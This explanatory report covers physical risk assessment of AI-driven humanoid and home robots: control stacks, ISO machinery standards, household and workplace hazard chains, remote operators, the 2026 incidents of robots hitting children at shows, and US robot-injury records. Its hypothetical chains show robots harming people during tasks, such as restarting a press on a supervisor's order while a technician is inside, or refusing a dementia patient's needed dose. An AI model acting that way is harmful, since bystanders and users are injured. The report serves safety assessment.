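# Assessing the physical risks of AI-driven robots before they are used in homes and workplaces

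## What is an embodied AI agent, and what does a physical risk assessment of one involve?

An embodied AI agent is a robot with an AI model that chooses its actions based on what the robot senses and what people tell it. It may have legs, wheels, or just a pair of arms on a stand. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes such machines as combining features of two older kinds of system: classical robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and software agents, which can reason about a task but cannot touch anything. An embodied agent's mistake can directly break a glass or injure a person, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually has physical effects only if a person acts on it.

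A physical risk assessment is done before a robot enters a home or workplace. It identifies how the robot might injure someone or damage something, how likely and how bad that would be, and what has to change before the robot is used. Engineers have assessed factory machinery this way for decades, and the same method applies to AI-driven robots. It is difficult to apply mainly because the maker cannot list in advance everything the robot will do.

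### From a spoken instruction to a moving arm

For years, robot builders combined separate modules for perception, planning and control, usually for one narrow task. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a research nonprofit, reports that since late 2023 companies have instead spent billions of dollars on large models that take instructions in ordinary language. The central component is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. One popular method starts with a model trained on images and text. Developers reassign some of its least-used tokens (the units of text it produces) to represent movements, then train it further on recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. The model then produces movements much as it once produced words, and it keeps some of its general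 knowledge.

A VLA is rarely used alone. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version of a layered arrangement that several makers now use. In one demonstration, a person asks Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf".

An embodied reasoning model sits at the top of the stack. It plans tasks, monitors the scene and calls on other software to move the robot's joints. For example, it may plan for the robot to walk to the table, pick up the can, carry it to the shelves and put it down. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers give the model a set of tools, such as a VLA and a navigation program, which it calls in turn while checking on video whether each step has worked. The checking is still rough. In Google's tests, the model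 put a video frame in the right fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time. When locating the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average, which is long enough to overfill a cup.

The next layer is the VLA, which takes a short goal ("pick up the watering can") and the current camera images and produces target positions for the hands, the torso or every joint. Makers run this layer at very different speeds. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian company Figure, describes a humanoid whose VLA produces 200 sets of joint targets a second, while *KinetIQ*, from another maker, Humanoid, describes a VLA that runs ten times a second. Humanoid's model predicts movements in chunks of one to two seconds and computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the last, so it may be working from a slightly out-of-date view of the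 room. If a toddler walks in front of the robot during that time, a lower layer may have to respond.

Below the VLA, a motion controller converts the targets into commands for each joint and keeps the robot upright. Figure's controller is also a neural network, trained on over 1,000 hours of human movement data and run 1,000 times a second. Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Another company, Humanoid, uses a learned policy for the legs but conventional calculation for the arms and torso, partly because hard limits on movement are "difficult to guarantee reliably at the policy level". Assessors have to rely on testing for a learned limit because they can't inspect it as they can an explicit one.

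Safety functions act between the robot's control system and the motors that lift the watering can off the table. A safety function is one whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as a speed limit or a protective stop, and designers normally run it on separate, much simpler hardware. *Built for the Real World*, from Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse humanoid Digit, describes an onboard safety computer that steps in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. It can trigger a "category 1" stop, in which the robot comes to a controlled halt before losing power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over.

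Google DeepMind recommends a similar division of labour in its model card (a developer's summary of a model's limits and tests) for *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). A reasoning model makes judgements about meaning, low-level controllers handle collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware can be added. In the card for the reasoning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Yet Hansen and Xu report that the same model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby. That behaviour is useful, but a robot maker can hardly count it as the safety function when the developer's own terms rule that use out.

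### What changes outside the cage

Compare an arm that welds car bodies behind a fence. It repeats a fixed program on parts that arrive in the same place each time, and the people who enter its cell have had training. An engineer can watch every movement it will ever make before production starts. After that, safety depends mostly on whether the fence and the switch on its gate work. Arms of this general kind dominate the Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*|

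 count, which comes from the International Federation of Robotics, of five million industrial robots at work worldwide in 2025.

Most of what made that check possible is missing with an embodied agent. An instruction like "Tidy the kitchen" doesn't correspond to a fixed list of movements. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Each movement could be slow and gentle, and the glass would still break. The objects are also unfamiliar. In September 2026 Figure reported that its robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 homes where they had not trained, compared with 9% for a model without the company's data on human behaviour. The completion rate does not measure how many of the failures could have hurt someone.

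The people nearby change too. A home may contain children, guests and others who haven't read the robot's manual, and a product liability lawyer writing for Mondaq suggests that buyers may need a warning that a robot cannot reliably tell a child from an adult. Software updates also change the robot. The Swiss robot maker Embodied AI (2026) advertises that its robots can use what earlier ones learned. This is convenient for owners but makes assessment harder, because the findings describe the version tested.

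By the end of 2026 such robots are on sale, though few do much unsupervised work. Gonzales (2026), in *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone*, reports that Agility counts more than 65,000 operating hours for Digit, with customers that include GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. The company keeps its deployed robots behind barriers. Figure's earlier humanoid spent ten months of 2025 in a pilot at a BMW plant, about 1,250 hours in all. For homes, 1X takes pre-orders for NEO at $20,000 or $499 a month and promises first US deliveries in 2026. The Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* by SMARTmania says NEO is in production but will do only basic chores alone at first. A remote employee will guide it through others, and cooking is blocked entirely. Unitree ships its R1 for $4,900. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries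 to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla has moved customer deliveries of Optimus to late 2027. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) relays one founder's rough estimate that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids last year and only a few thousand are working.

### The terms of an assessment

When a robot like Apollo carries its watering can through a living room, its swinging arm is a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm. The water is also a hazard if the can tips near a socket. Harm is the injury or damage that results, such as a bruise, an electric shock or a ruined carpet. Risk combines the severity of a harm with the probability that it occurs. PLC Academy's *Risk Assessment Example with ISO 12100* takes this definition from the main machinery standard. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the designers have added protective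 measures. It is never quite zero, so somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but can expect from ordinary human behaviour. For example, a child might hang on the robot's arm, or an owner might ask it to carry a pan of hot oil because it carried a watering can well. An assessor has to include these cases even if the manual forbids them.

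The operating domain is the set of places, people, objects, tasks and conditions that the assessment covers. The 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 shows why it matters. According to Autonomous Intelligence's *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*, the revision dropped the term "collaborative robot" and made collaboration a property of the application. The same arm may be acceptable for passing cardboard boxes to a colleague but not for passing knives. Google DeepMind's card for its on-device VLA sets a similar limit. The developers tested the model mainly on standing two-armed robots, and the card does not cover the risks of mobile robots or whole-body control. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

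### The ISO 12100 loop

The usual procedure comes from ISO 12100, a standard for all kinds of machinery whose current edition (ISO, 2010) was written long before VLAs existed. The assessor sets the limits of the machine, identifies hazards, estimates the risk of each, and decides whether it needs reducing. If it does, the assessor applies a measure to reduce it and repeats the process.

Fabrico, a software vendor, considers setting limits the step that teams rush. This step covers intended use and foreseeable misuse, the training of the people involved, the surroundings and the expected service life. Agility's engineers began with a shorter set of questions, "safe for what? For where? And for whom?" For a home robot, the answers might specify which rooms it may enter, whether there are stairs, what it may carry and whether infants live there. They should also specify the software version,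 since a new one may behave differently in the same room.

Hazard identification then covers the machine's whole life, including charging, cleaning and repair as well as normal work. The ISO draft for the next edition has separate headings for the machine's possible states and for unintended behaviour by the operator. An engineer can go through the movements of a fixed program one by one, but someone assessing an embodied agent has to reason from kinds of object and situation, and will miss some.

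To estimate a risk, the assessor considers how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. The probability depends on how often and how long people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether a person could avoid the harm once it begins. The assessor then evaluates the risk by deciding whether it is low enough or something must change.

According to the engineering summary *ISO 12100:2010*, designers who need to reduce a risk must start with safer design, then add safeguards, then give information to users, without skipping or reordering the steps. Safer design removes the hazard or weakens it. Embodied AI, for instance, puts its robot's motors in the torso, so that the arms are light and give way on contact. A safeguard, such as a fence or a protective stop, leaves the hazard in place but keeps it away from people. Information means warnings, manuals and training. The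 earlier steps come first because they are more reliable. A light arm stays light even when the software fails, while a protective stop needs a working sensor and computer. Warnings don't help people who can't read them, such as young children.

Returning to the start of the loop matters because a measure against one hazard can create another, as happened at Agility. The company once added a safety controller outside its robot, Digit, connected by a communication link. If the link had problems, Digit fell over, which created risks the engineers had not accounted for. The onboard safety computer and controlled stop came later.

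### How the rating works

If a safeguard depends on electronics, the assessor also needs to know how reliable those electronics must be. The companion standard ISO 13849-1 answers with a performance level, a grade from "a" to "e" based on the probability that the safety function fails dangerously in an hour of operation. Three two-way choices give the required grade:

| Possible injury | Exposure | Can the person avoid it? | Required level |
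|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, reversible | Seldom or short | Possible | a |
| Slight, reversible | Seldom or short | Scarcely possible | b |
| Slight, reversible | Frequent or long | Possible | b |
| Slight, reversible | Frequent or long | Scarcely possible | c |
| Serious, irreversible | Seldom or short | Possible | c |
| Serious, irreversible | Seldom or short | Scarcely possible | d |
| Serious, irreversible | Frequent or long | Possible | d |
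| Serious, irreversible | Frequent or long | Scarcely possible | e |

Suppose a home robot's arm could blind a small child. The injury is serious, and the child is around all day and cannot dodge, so the function that limits the arm's speed needs level e, which allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. If the arm normally moves slowly enough for the child to get clear, the requirement drops to level d, which allows less than one in a million hours. If the arm is so light and soft that it can only bruise, the requirement drops to level c, even if the child cannot dodge. Better design therefore lowers the reliability required of the electronics. According to The Robot Report, Digit's safety computer provides functions at level d.

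Other schemes use finer scales. IEC 62061, another machine safety standard, gives assessors up to five values for each factor, according to the sensor maker Leuze. Exposure of more than ten minutes at least once a day scores 5, and exposure once a week scores 4. The extra detail can suggest more precision than the inputs support. The Bureau of Indian Standards says in its guidance that the benefit of risk assessment comes from the discipline of the process "rather than the precision of the results". Leuze also points out that the simpler method always returns a required level, even for the mildest risk, so the assessor has to judge when to stop.

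A larger limit is that the grade applies only to the safety function, not to the AI model above it. The Physical AI Safety Institute puts typical success rates for robot models at around 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled benchmarks. Failures per task can't be compared directly with dangerous failures per hour, which the grade is based on, and many failed tasks end with the robot merely freezing. But the gap is wide enough to explain why makers don't let the model control the protective stop. This separation works well for a moving arm, because a simple device can measure speed or distance and stop the arm. It works much less well for a semantic hazard, a danger that comes from what objects are and mean. A robot can pour bleach into a drinking cup slowly, gently and within every speed limit, and recognising the danger then depends on the AI models, which have no performance level.

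## Which hazards matter in a home?

Many harmless things in a home become dangerous in the wrong place, and a household robot's job is largely to move things. BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, a consumer leaflet from Britain's standards body, lists chores such robots might do: fetching drinks and plates of food, picking objects up from the floor, switching equipment on or off, and helping someone out of bed or into the bath. None of these chores requires much speed, but each puts the robot close to hot liquid, a live appliance, small objects or a person who can't easily get away.

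### From a chore to an injury

An assessor can write out each hazard as a chain of events and then look for the link that is easiest to break. For example, a child could be scalded after someone asks the robot for tea. The robot carries the mug in without spilling and sets it on a low table, where a one-year-old reaches up and pulls it over her face and chest. A lidded mug would break the chain, and so would a rule that the robot must hand hot drinks directly to an adult. Either is more dependable than relying on a model to judge each time what a child can reach.

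A robot can start a fire while doing a chore unrelated to cooking. For example, a robot tidying a kitchen might move a tea towel from a chair to the nearest clear surface, which is a hob that somebody has just used. The towel could catch fire after the robot has left the room. 1X bans its home robot NEO from cooking, which removes many fire hazards but perhaps not this one, because the task is tidying.

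A robot wiping down a worktop can push water into an extension lead behind the kettle, and the next person to pull the plug with a wet hand may get a shock. In a modern house a breaker will usually cut the current in time, but many older houses don't have one.

A robot can move medicines to where a child can reach them without anyone noticing. For example, if a grandfather leaves his heart tablets on the dining table, the robot might put them in the drawer where the crayons are kept because it has free space. Cleaning products can cause harm even in a house without children. If the robot adds an acidic limescale remover to a bucket of bleach, the mixture gives off chlorine gas.

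Choking and food poisoning can come from food that looks normal. A robot might serve a two-year-old the same fruit salad as the parents, with the grapes whole. It might also find cooked chicken that has been on the counter all afternoon and put it back in the fridge, and the family eats it the next day. A camera image can't show how long the chicken was out, so the robot would need a record of when it first saw the dish.

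Sharp and heavy objects are more familiar hazards. A robot might load a dishwasher with the knives pointing up, and someone could stumble against the open rack. It might also lose its grip on a cast-iron pot while taking it down from a high shelf with a person standing underneath.

Stairs are a hazard for a home robot, and the robot can make them more dangerous for people. Suppose a robot carrying a laundry basket is called away and leaves the basket on the top step. An older woman coming out of her bedroom in the dark could trip over it. ISO's (2020) report on test methods for personal care robots describes how to check that a robot stops before a drop in the floor, but it lists no test for objects the robot leaves on the stairs.

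The robot's battery is a hazard even when the robot is idle. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells battery testing, says specialised US standards treat 1 kilowatt-hour as the threshold for a large battery, a size usually limited to commercial and industrial use. It says a humanoid's pack may exceed that many times over, though it names no model. The chain of events might begin when a child knocks the robot off a step and dents a cell. The robot seems fine, but that night, while it is charging in the hallway, the cell short-circuits and heats up until it sets off neighbouring cells, a process called thermal runaway. Toxic smoke fills the hallway, which is also the way out of the home.

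Exponent bases its warning on e-bikes, e-scooters and hoverboards, which spread into homes faster than rules for them were developed. Many makers had not expected water getting into the battery pack to become a leading cause of failures. Some early designs that looked sound on paper failed to stop one bad cell from igniting the whole pack. A home robot will also be exposed to spills and knocks, so its maker should test the pack wet and dented as well as new. Wider spacing and heat barriers between cells can contain a failure. Where the robot charges also matters, and Exponent says regulators have yet to decide what a high-energy home robot needs beyond an ordinary socket.

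The last category is harm by omission, which can happen without any dangerous movement by the robot. For example, a man asks the robot to heat some soup and turn off the hob when it boils, then goes to lie down. Halfway through, the robot's battery runs low and it leaves for its charger, so the pan boils dry and burns. The man would probably have stayed in the kitchen if he had not been counting on the robot, so an assessor has to list what people will stop doing once they own the robot, as well as what the robot does. An induction hob with its own cut-off would protect him even if the robot did not come back.

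### Why a gentle robot can still injure

In most of these chains the robot never touches the person it hurts. A force limit caps how hard the robot may press or strike, so it protects people only from contact with the robot's body. In the first example, the child pulls the tea over herself minutes after the robot has gone, and every force reading from the delivery would be within the limit.

Better touch sensing addresses only some household hazards. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) describes Figure's home humanoid, the Figure 03, as having foam-padded limbs and sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. Those features should reduce bruises and broken glasses. But a glass of water and a glass of drain cleaner both exert roughly two newtons on the robot's hand, and the danger depends on what is in the glass and who might drink it.

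Designers can guard against some semantic hazards with simple sensors, locks and maps. A temperature sensor in the robot's hand could stop it from putting down anything hot except at an approved spot. A lock on the medicine cupboard keeps out robots as well as children, as long as the robot has no key. A map can keep the robot out of the nursery. These measures work when the danger has a temperature, a weight or a fixed location, but the AI models still have to recognise hazards such as whole grapes or old chicken.

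ISO's 2020 report includes a test of object identification, under the reliability of autonomous decisions. But the maker chooses which tests to run, and with what settings, based on its own risk assessment, so a maker that never thought of grapes is unlikely to test for them. Research has also focused more on the robot's body. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety. The trends he identifies in that area are collision avoidance, mechanisms that give way on contact, and control that copes with hardware faults and falls.

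### Who is in the house

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that older residents, children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in a home and should not be treated as edge cases. He says a robot that is safe only around healthy adults in tidy rooms is not really a domestic robot. Who is in the home affects the risk rating, because many of these people could not avoid the harm.

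Babies and toddlers are most at risk from nearly every hazard above. They crawl behind the robot and put things in their mouths. Childproofing mostly means keeping dangerous things high up or behind a latch, and a robot with hands can undo this in a single round of tidying by moving them within reach.

Older people fall and break bones more easily. Many also steady themselves on furniture, and some will grab the robot's arm, whether or not it was designed to bear weight. The engineering data may not describe older people well. Under a footnote in the draft revision of the home-robot standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), users of the standard should consider whether the figures in certain older standards, including one on how fast people's bodies approach a machine, suit elderly people and children.

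If a user has dementia, following their instructions can be hazardous. For example, a woman who has forgotten taking her evening tablets may ask the robot for them again. Obeying her would give her a double dose, but a robot that always refuses may withhold a dose she needs. Force limits don't prevent either error, so the maker needs to give the robot a record of her doses and a way to call a carer.

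Visitors haven't chosen the robot and don't know how it behaves, and the robot has no information about their allergies or their children's ages. Pets get underfoot, pull at cables and eat what the robot drops, which could include grapes or chocolate, both poisonous to dogs. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), the current edition of the standard, covers domestic animals and property where appropriate. The draft's scope is limited primarily to human safety and doesn't mention animals or property.

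An assessor should rate each hazard for the least able person who is regularly in the home, even if the buyer is a fit adult who has accepted the risk for himself. In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study that asked members of the public about wellbeing robots, participants wanted makers to test the robots on a wide range of people. Lee adds that older adults are often the intended users of care robots but have no systematic place in the groups that write the standard.

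### What household accidents suggest about priorities

Makers can't give every hazard equal attention, but common household accidents suggest which to address first. In rich countries, falls send more people to hospital than any other household accident. Cooking is a leading cause of house fires, often because someone left a pan unattended. Hot drinks and other hot liquids cause many of the burns in small children. This broad pattern is well established, although the exact shares vary by country and with how hospitals record injuries. The priorities below are a judgement for a robot with hands that works throughout the home.

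| Hazard | In ordinary homes | What the robot changes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips and stairs | The most common serious accident, above all for older people | It parks in passages and puts things down on floors | High |
| Burns and scalds | Common among small children | It carries hot food and drink past them | High |
| Cooking fires and forgotten pans | Less common than falls, but one fire can kill a family | People stop watching the hob | High if the robot may use the hob |
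| Medicines and chemicals | Toddlers often swallow them, sometimes with severe results | It opens cupboards that keep children out | High |
| Choking | Rare, but death can follow within minutes | It serves food and sorts small objects | High with young children |
| The robot's battery | No long record for humanoids | It adds a large pack that moves and gets knocked | Medium |
| Sharp or dropped objects | Very common, mostly minor | It handles knives and lifts heavy pots | Medium |
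| Spoiled food | Common, mostly mild | It stores food without checking its age | Medium, higher for frail people |
| Electricity and water | Rare where modern breakers protect the circuit | It cleans around sockets | Lower |

This order is only a first guess, because the records describe people and appliances. A robot that changes light bulbs prevents people from falling off ladders while doing it, but may cause other accidents, such as dropping the old bulb on someone. The record of a scald may name the kettle but omit who filled it and why the mug was on a low table. Robots will also make different mistakes from people. Hardly any adult would put heart tablets in a crayon drawer, so past cases are little help in estimating how often a robot will do it.

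The risk also depends on how many robots are in use. If 10,000 robots each carry three hot drinks a day, they carry about 11 million a year. If one drink in a million spills on a person, the fleet causes about 11 scalds a year, spread across so many homes that no single family would see a pattern. A faulty software update can also put the same mistake into thousands of homes overnight, whereas a careless person endangers one household at a time.

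Better figures will have to come from robots in use in homes. In March 2026 Ingold was urging US regulators to act before the first serious home-robot injury, which suggests he knew of none. That is weak evidence of safety, because so few homes have robots. Makers could improve the evidence by recording near misses, such as a mug left within a child's reach, along with the hours each robot worked and the kind of household.

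### A person at the other end

Some makers, including 1X, will have a remote employee take over chores the robot can't yet do alone. This person may be the best safeguard against semantic hazards, because they can recognise drain cleaner, notice that the stair gate is open and cut the grapes in half.

An operator is much less useful against a fast physical hazard. Suppose the picture arrives 0.2 seconds late, the operator takes 0.3 seconds to react, and the command takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the robot. In those 0.6 seconds, a robot hand moving at half a metre a second travels 30 centimetres, and a running toddler travels further. The robot therefore needs an onboard protective stop that works even when the operator is telling it to carry on.

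The operator's view is also limited. A head camera pointed at the sink doesn't show a baby behind the robot, and steam or a tilted lens can make a full pan look half empty. An operator who has never visited the home doesn't know which cupboard holds the medicines unless the family has told them.

If a robot loses its Wi-Fi connection, stopping is usually right when its arm is moving towards someone. It may be wrong when there is a pan on the hob, or when an older man is leaning on the arm to get out of a chair. Each task therefore needs its own fallback, such as turning off the hob before it stops, or holding still and calling a carer. ISO describes tests for lost communication, for disconnecting and reconnecting a controller, and for commands from several controllers at once. The last of these matters at home because the owner's phone and the operator's console may send opposite instructions.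 ISO's 2024 draft also has a heading for one controller that runs several robots, an arrangement that would save on staff but divide the operator's attention.

A nearby operator can also lose control of a robot. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports that a humanoid kicked the remote controller out of its engineer's hands. He picked it up and regained control, and nobody was hurt. Neither the developers nor the authorities have announced a cause. Whatever the cause, the robot's own motion could knock away the device meant to stop it, so an assessor should check whether the same could happen with a home robot.

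Before counting a remote operator as a protective measure, an assessor needs to know from the maker the usual and worst delays, how many robots one person watches, what training that person has, and what the robot does when the link fails. How the maker counts experience also matters, because a thousand safe hours in which people took over the hard parts are evidence about the robot and its operators together, but poor evidence about the same robot working alone.

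### The robots that hit children at shows

In 2026 the best-known injuries from humanoids happened at public performances. The first was in China's Shaanxi province on 21 March. Lenta.ru's *Робот ударил ребенка в лицо и попал на видео* (2026) reports that a robot in a dance show came too close to the audience, spun round and hit a child in the face with its arm. The organisers led the robot away. Infobae identifies it as a Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid, and says its arm also brushed a second child.

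The second incident happened at an amusement park in Xinjiang, and video of it spread in early June. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) describes footage of a robot throwing punches to music while children and adults stand around it. The robot turns and kicks a boy, who doubles over. Chinese state media said the park paused the performance and the boy was not seriously hurt. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, also identifies the robot as the G1.

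That much is reasonably well supported, because the videos show two children being hit and several outlets agree on the main facts. The other details are less certain. According to Prada's subheading, engineers said the robot was working "as intended", but the article quotes no engineer. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, puts the G1's kick at about 100 newtons without saying who measured it, and likens it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object. But an object of that mass exerts roughly 100 newtons just by resting on a surface. The peak force of a kick depends on the foot's speed, the mass behind it and how long the contact lasts, so the figure is of little use for judging the boy's injury.

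Other clips are even weaker evidence. Infobae describes one in which a humanoid thrashes about among workers, supposedly on its first day on the job. No official has commented on it, and the robot's model is unknown. In another, from a shop in the Russian city of Saratov, a customer shoves a robot, which then kicks and flails at him until two employees hold it. Infobae blames software or calibration faults for most of the documented cases, though viewers may see anger in this one. A short video isn't enough to tell whether the cause was a fault, a stunt or someone pressing a button.

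Both children were apparently hit by scripted motion. Infobae says the G1 in the March case was performing a choreography, and Lim describes a growing fashion in China for events where humanoids perform programmed moves. The cases are therefore poor evidence of whether a VLA would select a dangerous action in a kitchen. Two injuries also don't give a rate without a count of the shows and the people who attended. The cases are much better evidence about crowds, because children walked or leaned into the space that the robot's limbs were about to sweep, the adults let them, and the robot kept moving.

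A dancing humanoid could easily kick someone at home. A parent who owns one may well have it dance at a birthday party, which is reasonably foreseeable misuse even if the manual tells everyone to keep back. The maker could program the robot to start dancing only when the floor is clear for the length of its leg plus its stopping distance, and to stop when somebody steps inside that area. The clear area also needs to allow for falls. NDTV's *Weightlifting Robot Loses Balance, Crashes Into Judges' Table* (2026) reports a fall at a competition in Beijing in August, and Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) describes another at a sports day in Xinjiang as children ran onto the field.

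### ISO 13482 and its revision

The standard that applies most closely to home robots is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, which do chores; physical assistants, which help a person move; and person carriers. It allows for contact between robots and people, and for users of any age or ability. It excludes toys, medical devices, industrial robots and anything faster than 20 kilometres an hour. ISO also acknowledged in 2014 that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury from collisions.

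The draft revision widens the scope to service robots in general, in homes and commercial settings, but drops the clauses on robots that carry people. It adds material on cybersecurity and robots that use lifts, and has sections on battery hazards, autonomous decisions and actions, and whether people notice the robot. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers remain under their own standards.

National standards bodies voted on that draft in late 2024, and ISO registered a final draft for formal approval in July 2025. ISO still listed it in the approval phase in June 2026. The 2014 edition was still in force, although Ingold writes that ISO updated the standard in 2025. A separate project covers robots that must balance to stay upright, but only industrial ones. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports a target of May 2028 for that project and says its drafters are trying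 to avoid overlap with ISO 13482.

Lee told IEEE Spectrum that the revision names the difficult hazards but lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for hazards that arise between a robot and the people around it, as when each reacts to the other. He expects the unresolved questions to end up in non-binding guidance or a later revision. The draft's definitions give his complaint some support. ISO defines a "hazardous force" as one that creates an unacceptable risk, which leaves the maker to work out how much force that is.

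The interview includes no reply from ISO, but ISO's documents address part of the criticism. The draft sets binding requirements for the reliability of safety functions, and most of its general hazard sections include a part on verification. The 2020 report adds methods for testing hot surfaces, collisions, force control and slippery floors. Enforcement is not a standards body's job, and ISO standards are voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires them.

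Lee's narrower point still holds, because none of the listed tests puts a robot in a cluttered room with a confused user, a toddler and a hot drink. ISO also warned in 2020 that few people had tried or evaluated the existing tests, and that too few laboratories had the equipment to run the same test and compare results.

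## Which hazards matter in a workplace?

Loads in a factory or warehouse are heavier than those in a home, and many of the machines around the robot could kill someone on their own. A workplace also has an employer who decides who may enter and what they do. The employer's control is strongest during normal production and weakest when a machine jams and someone goes in to fix it, which is when many of the recorded deaths happened.

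### From a task to an injury

When a robot crushes someone, it usually pins them against a fixed object. In 1984 a die-casting operator entered a robot's working area to do maintenance, and the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole, according to *Robotics*, a web page from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. In open space the robot might only have knocked him over. An engineer can mark every trapping point around a fixed arm on a drawing, but a walking robot can create a new one beside any column, rack or parked pallet.

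A carried load can hit someone even if the robot's body stays clear. Suppose a humanoid takes a two-metre length of metal trim from a rack and turns towards the assembly line. Its software keeps its arms away from people but doesn't account for the far end of the trim, which swings round at head height and hits a packer in the next bay. Carrying long items upright would prevent the collision, as would enlarging the space the robot keeps clear to allow for the load.

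Some protective measures can make a robot drop its load. For example, a robot may be holding a box by suction above a worker who has stepped too close. The protective stop halts the robot but also cuts power to the vacuum pump, so the box falls on the worker's foot. A gripper that stays closed without power avoids this.

A robot can cause a forklift accident without touching anything. Suppose a driver coming down an aisle expects people to wait at the corner, but a robot walks out. The driver brakes hard, and the load slides off the forks onto someone walking alongside. The robot's log would show a normal trip with no contact.

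Unexpected start-up is a hazard during maintenance, fault clearing and teaching (guiding the robot through the positions it has to learn), because the worker is close to the robot and believes it will stay still. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, describes a laser-guided forklift that restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Clearing an obstruction may allow such a vehicle to move again.

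Robots can also interfere with other machines, and an embodied agent could do so by following an ordinary instruction. Suppose a technician is inside the guard of a stamping press, removing a bent part, and a supervisor who can't see the technician tells the robot to restart the line. The robot closes the gate and presses the reset button, and the press comes down while the technician is still inside.

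Hazardous materials may escape without anyone noticing. For example, a robot moving drums of acid might pick up one that has a damaged seam and leaks all the way to the store. A person would probably smell the acid or see the trail, but a robot without a suitable sensor might carry on and fetch the next drum, leaving acid on the floor that could burn anyone who touches it.

Strain comes from the pace of the work. If a robot takes a five-kilogram part from a worker every ten seconds, the worker lifts about 12.6 tonnes in seven hours. The robot can keep up this pace, but the worker may injure a shoulder after a few weeks. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, attributed 222 of 1,076 claims to overexertion and similar strain. This category includes loading parts for a robot and lifting the robot's own components.

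### What the accident records show

Layne counted deaths, and Suresh and colleagues counted insurance claims of every severity. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) examines severe injuries.

| Study | Cases | Where the cases come from | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 41 deaths, 1992–2017 | National census of fatal work injuries | 34 involved stationary robots and 7 mobile ones |
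| Sanders and colleagues | 77 accidents with 93 injuries, 2015–2022 | Employers' severe injury reports to OSHA | Finger amputations and fractures |
| Suresh and colleagues | 1,076 claims, 2001–2020 | Ohio's state-run insurance system | 58% from contact with objects or equipment |

Finding the cases was difficult because US injury records had no separate code for robots. Layne searched short accident descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. He believes he missed some deaths and suggests that searching for words such as "manipulator" and "effector" might have found more. Suresh and colleagues included those words in their search, which produced 2,399 possible claims. Three reviewers read each claim, and the team kept 1,076.

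The death toll depends heavily on how deaths are counted. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* cites an earlier figure of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US research agency where Layne works. That is about 50% more than Layne's total, over a shorter period. The OSHA reports also leave out Michigan, because they come only from states where the federal agency enforces the rules. Layne found six deaths in Michigan, tied with Ohio for the most in any state.

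The records give more detail about what people were doing. In 32 of the 41 deaths in Layne's study, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the worker. Maintenance appears in 24 of the descriptions, and 17 of those include the specific task. In 12 of those 17 cases, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These are routine jobs, and an AI-driven robot that drops or misplaces things will probably create more of them.

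Layne treats these numbers as minimums because many descriptions leave out the task. Maintenance appears in 42% of cases before 2005 and 73% afterwards, but the later descriptions are more detailed, so the rise may only reflect better records.

None of these studies shows how dangerous it is to work near a robot. Layne's total averages about 1.6 deaths a year. To turn that into a rate, he would need to know the hours people spent within reach of robots, which the census doesn't record. The number of robots would be a poor substitute, because a robot arm behind a fence can run all year with nobody near it. Suresh and colleagues couldn't calculate a rate either, because they lacked reliable employee counts for some employers.

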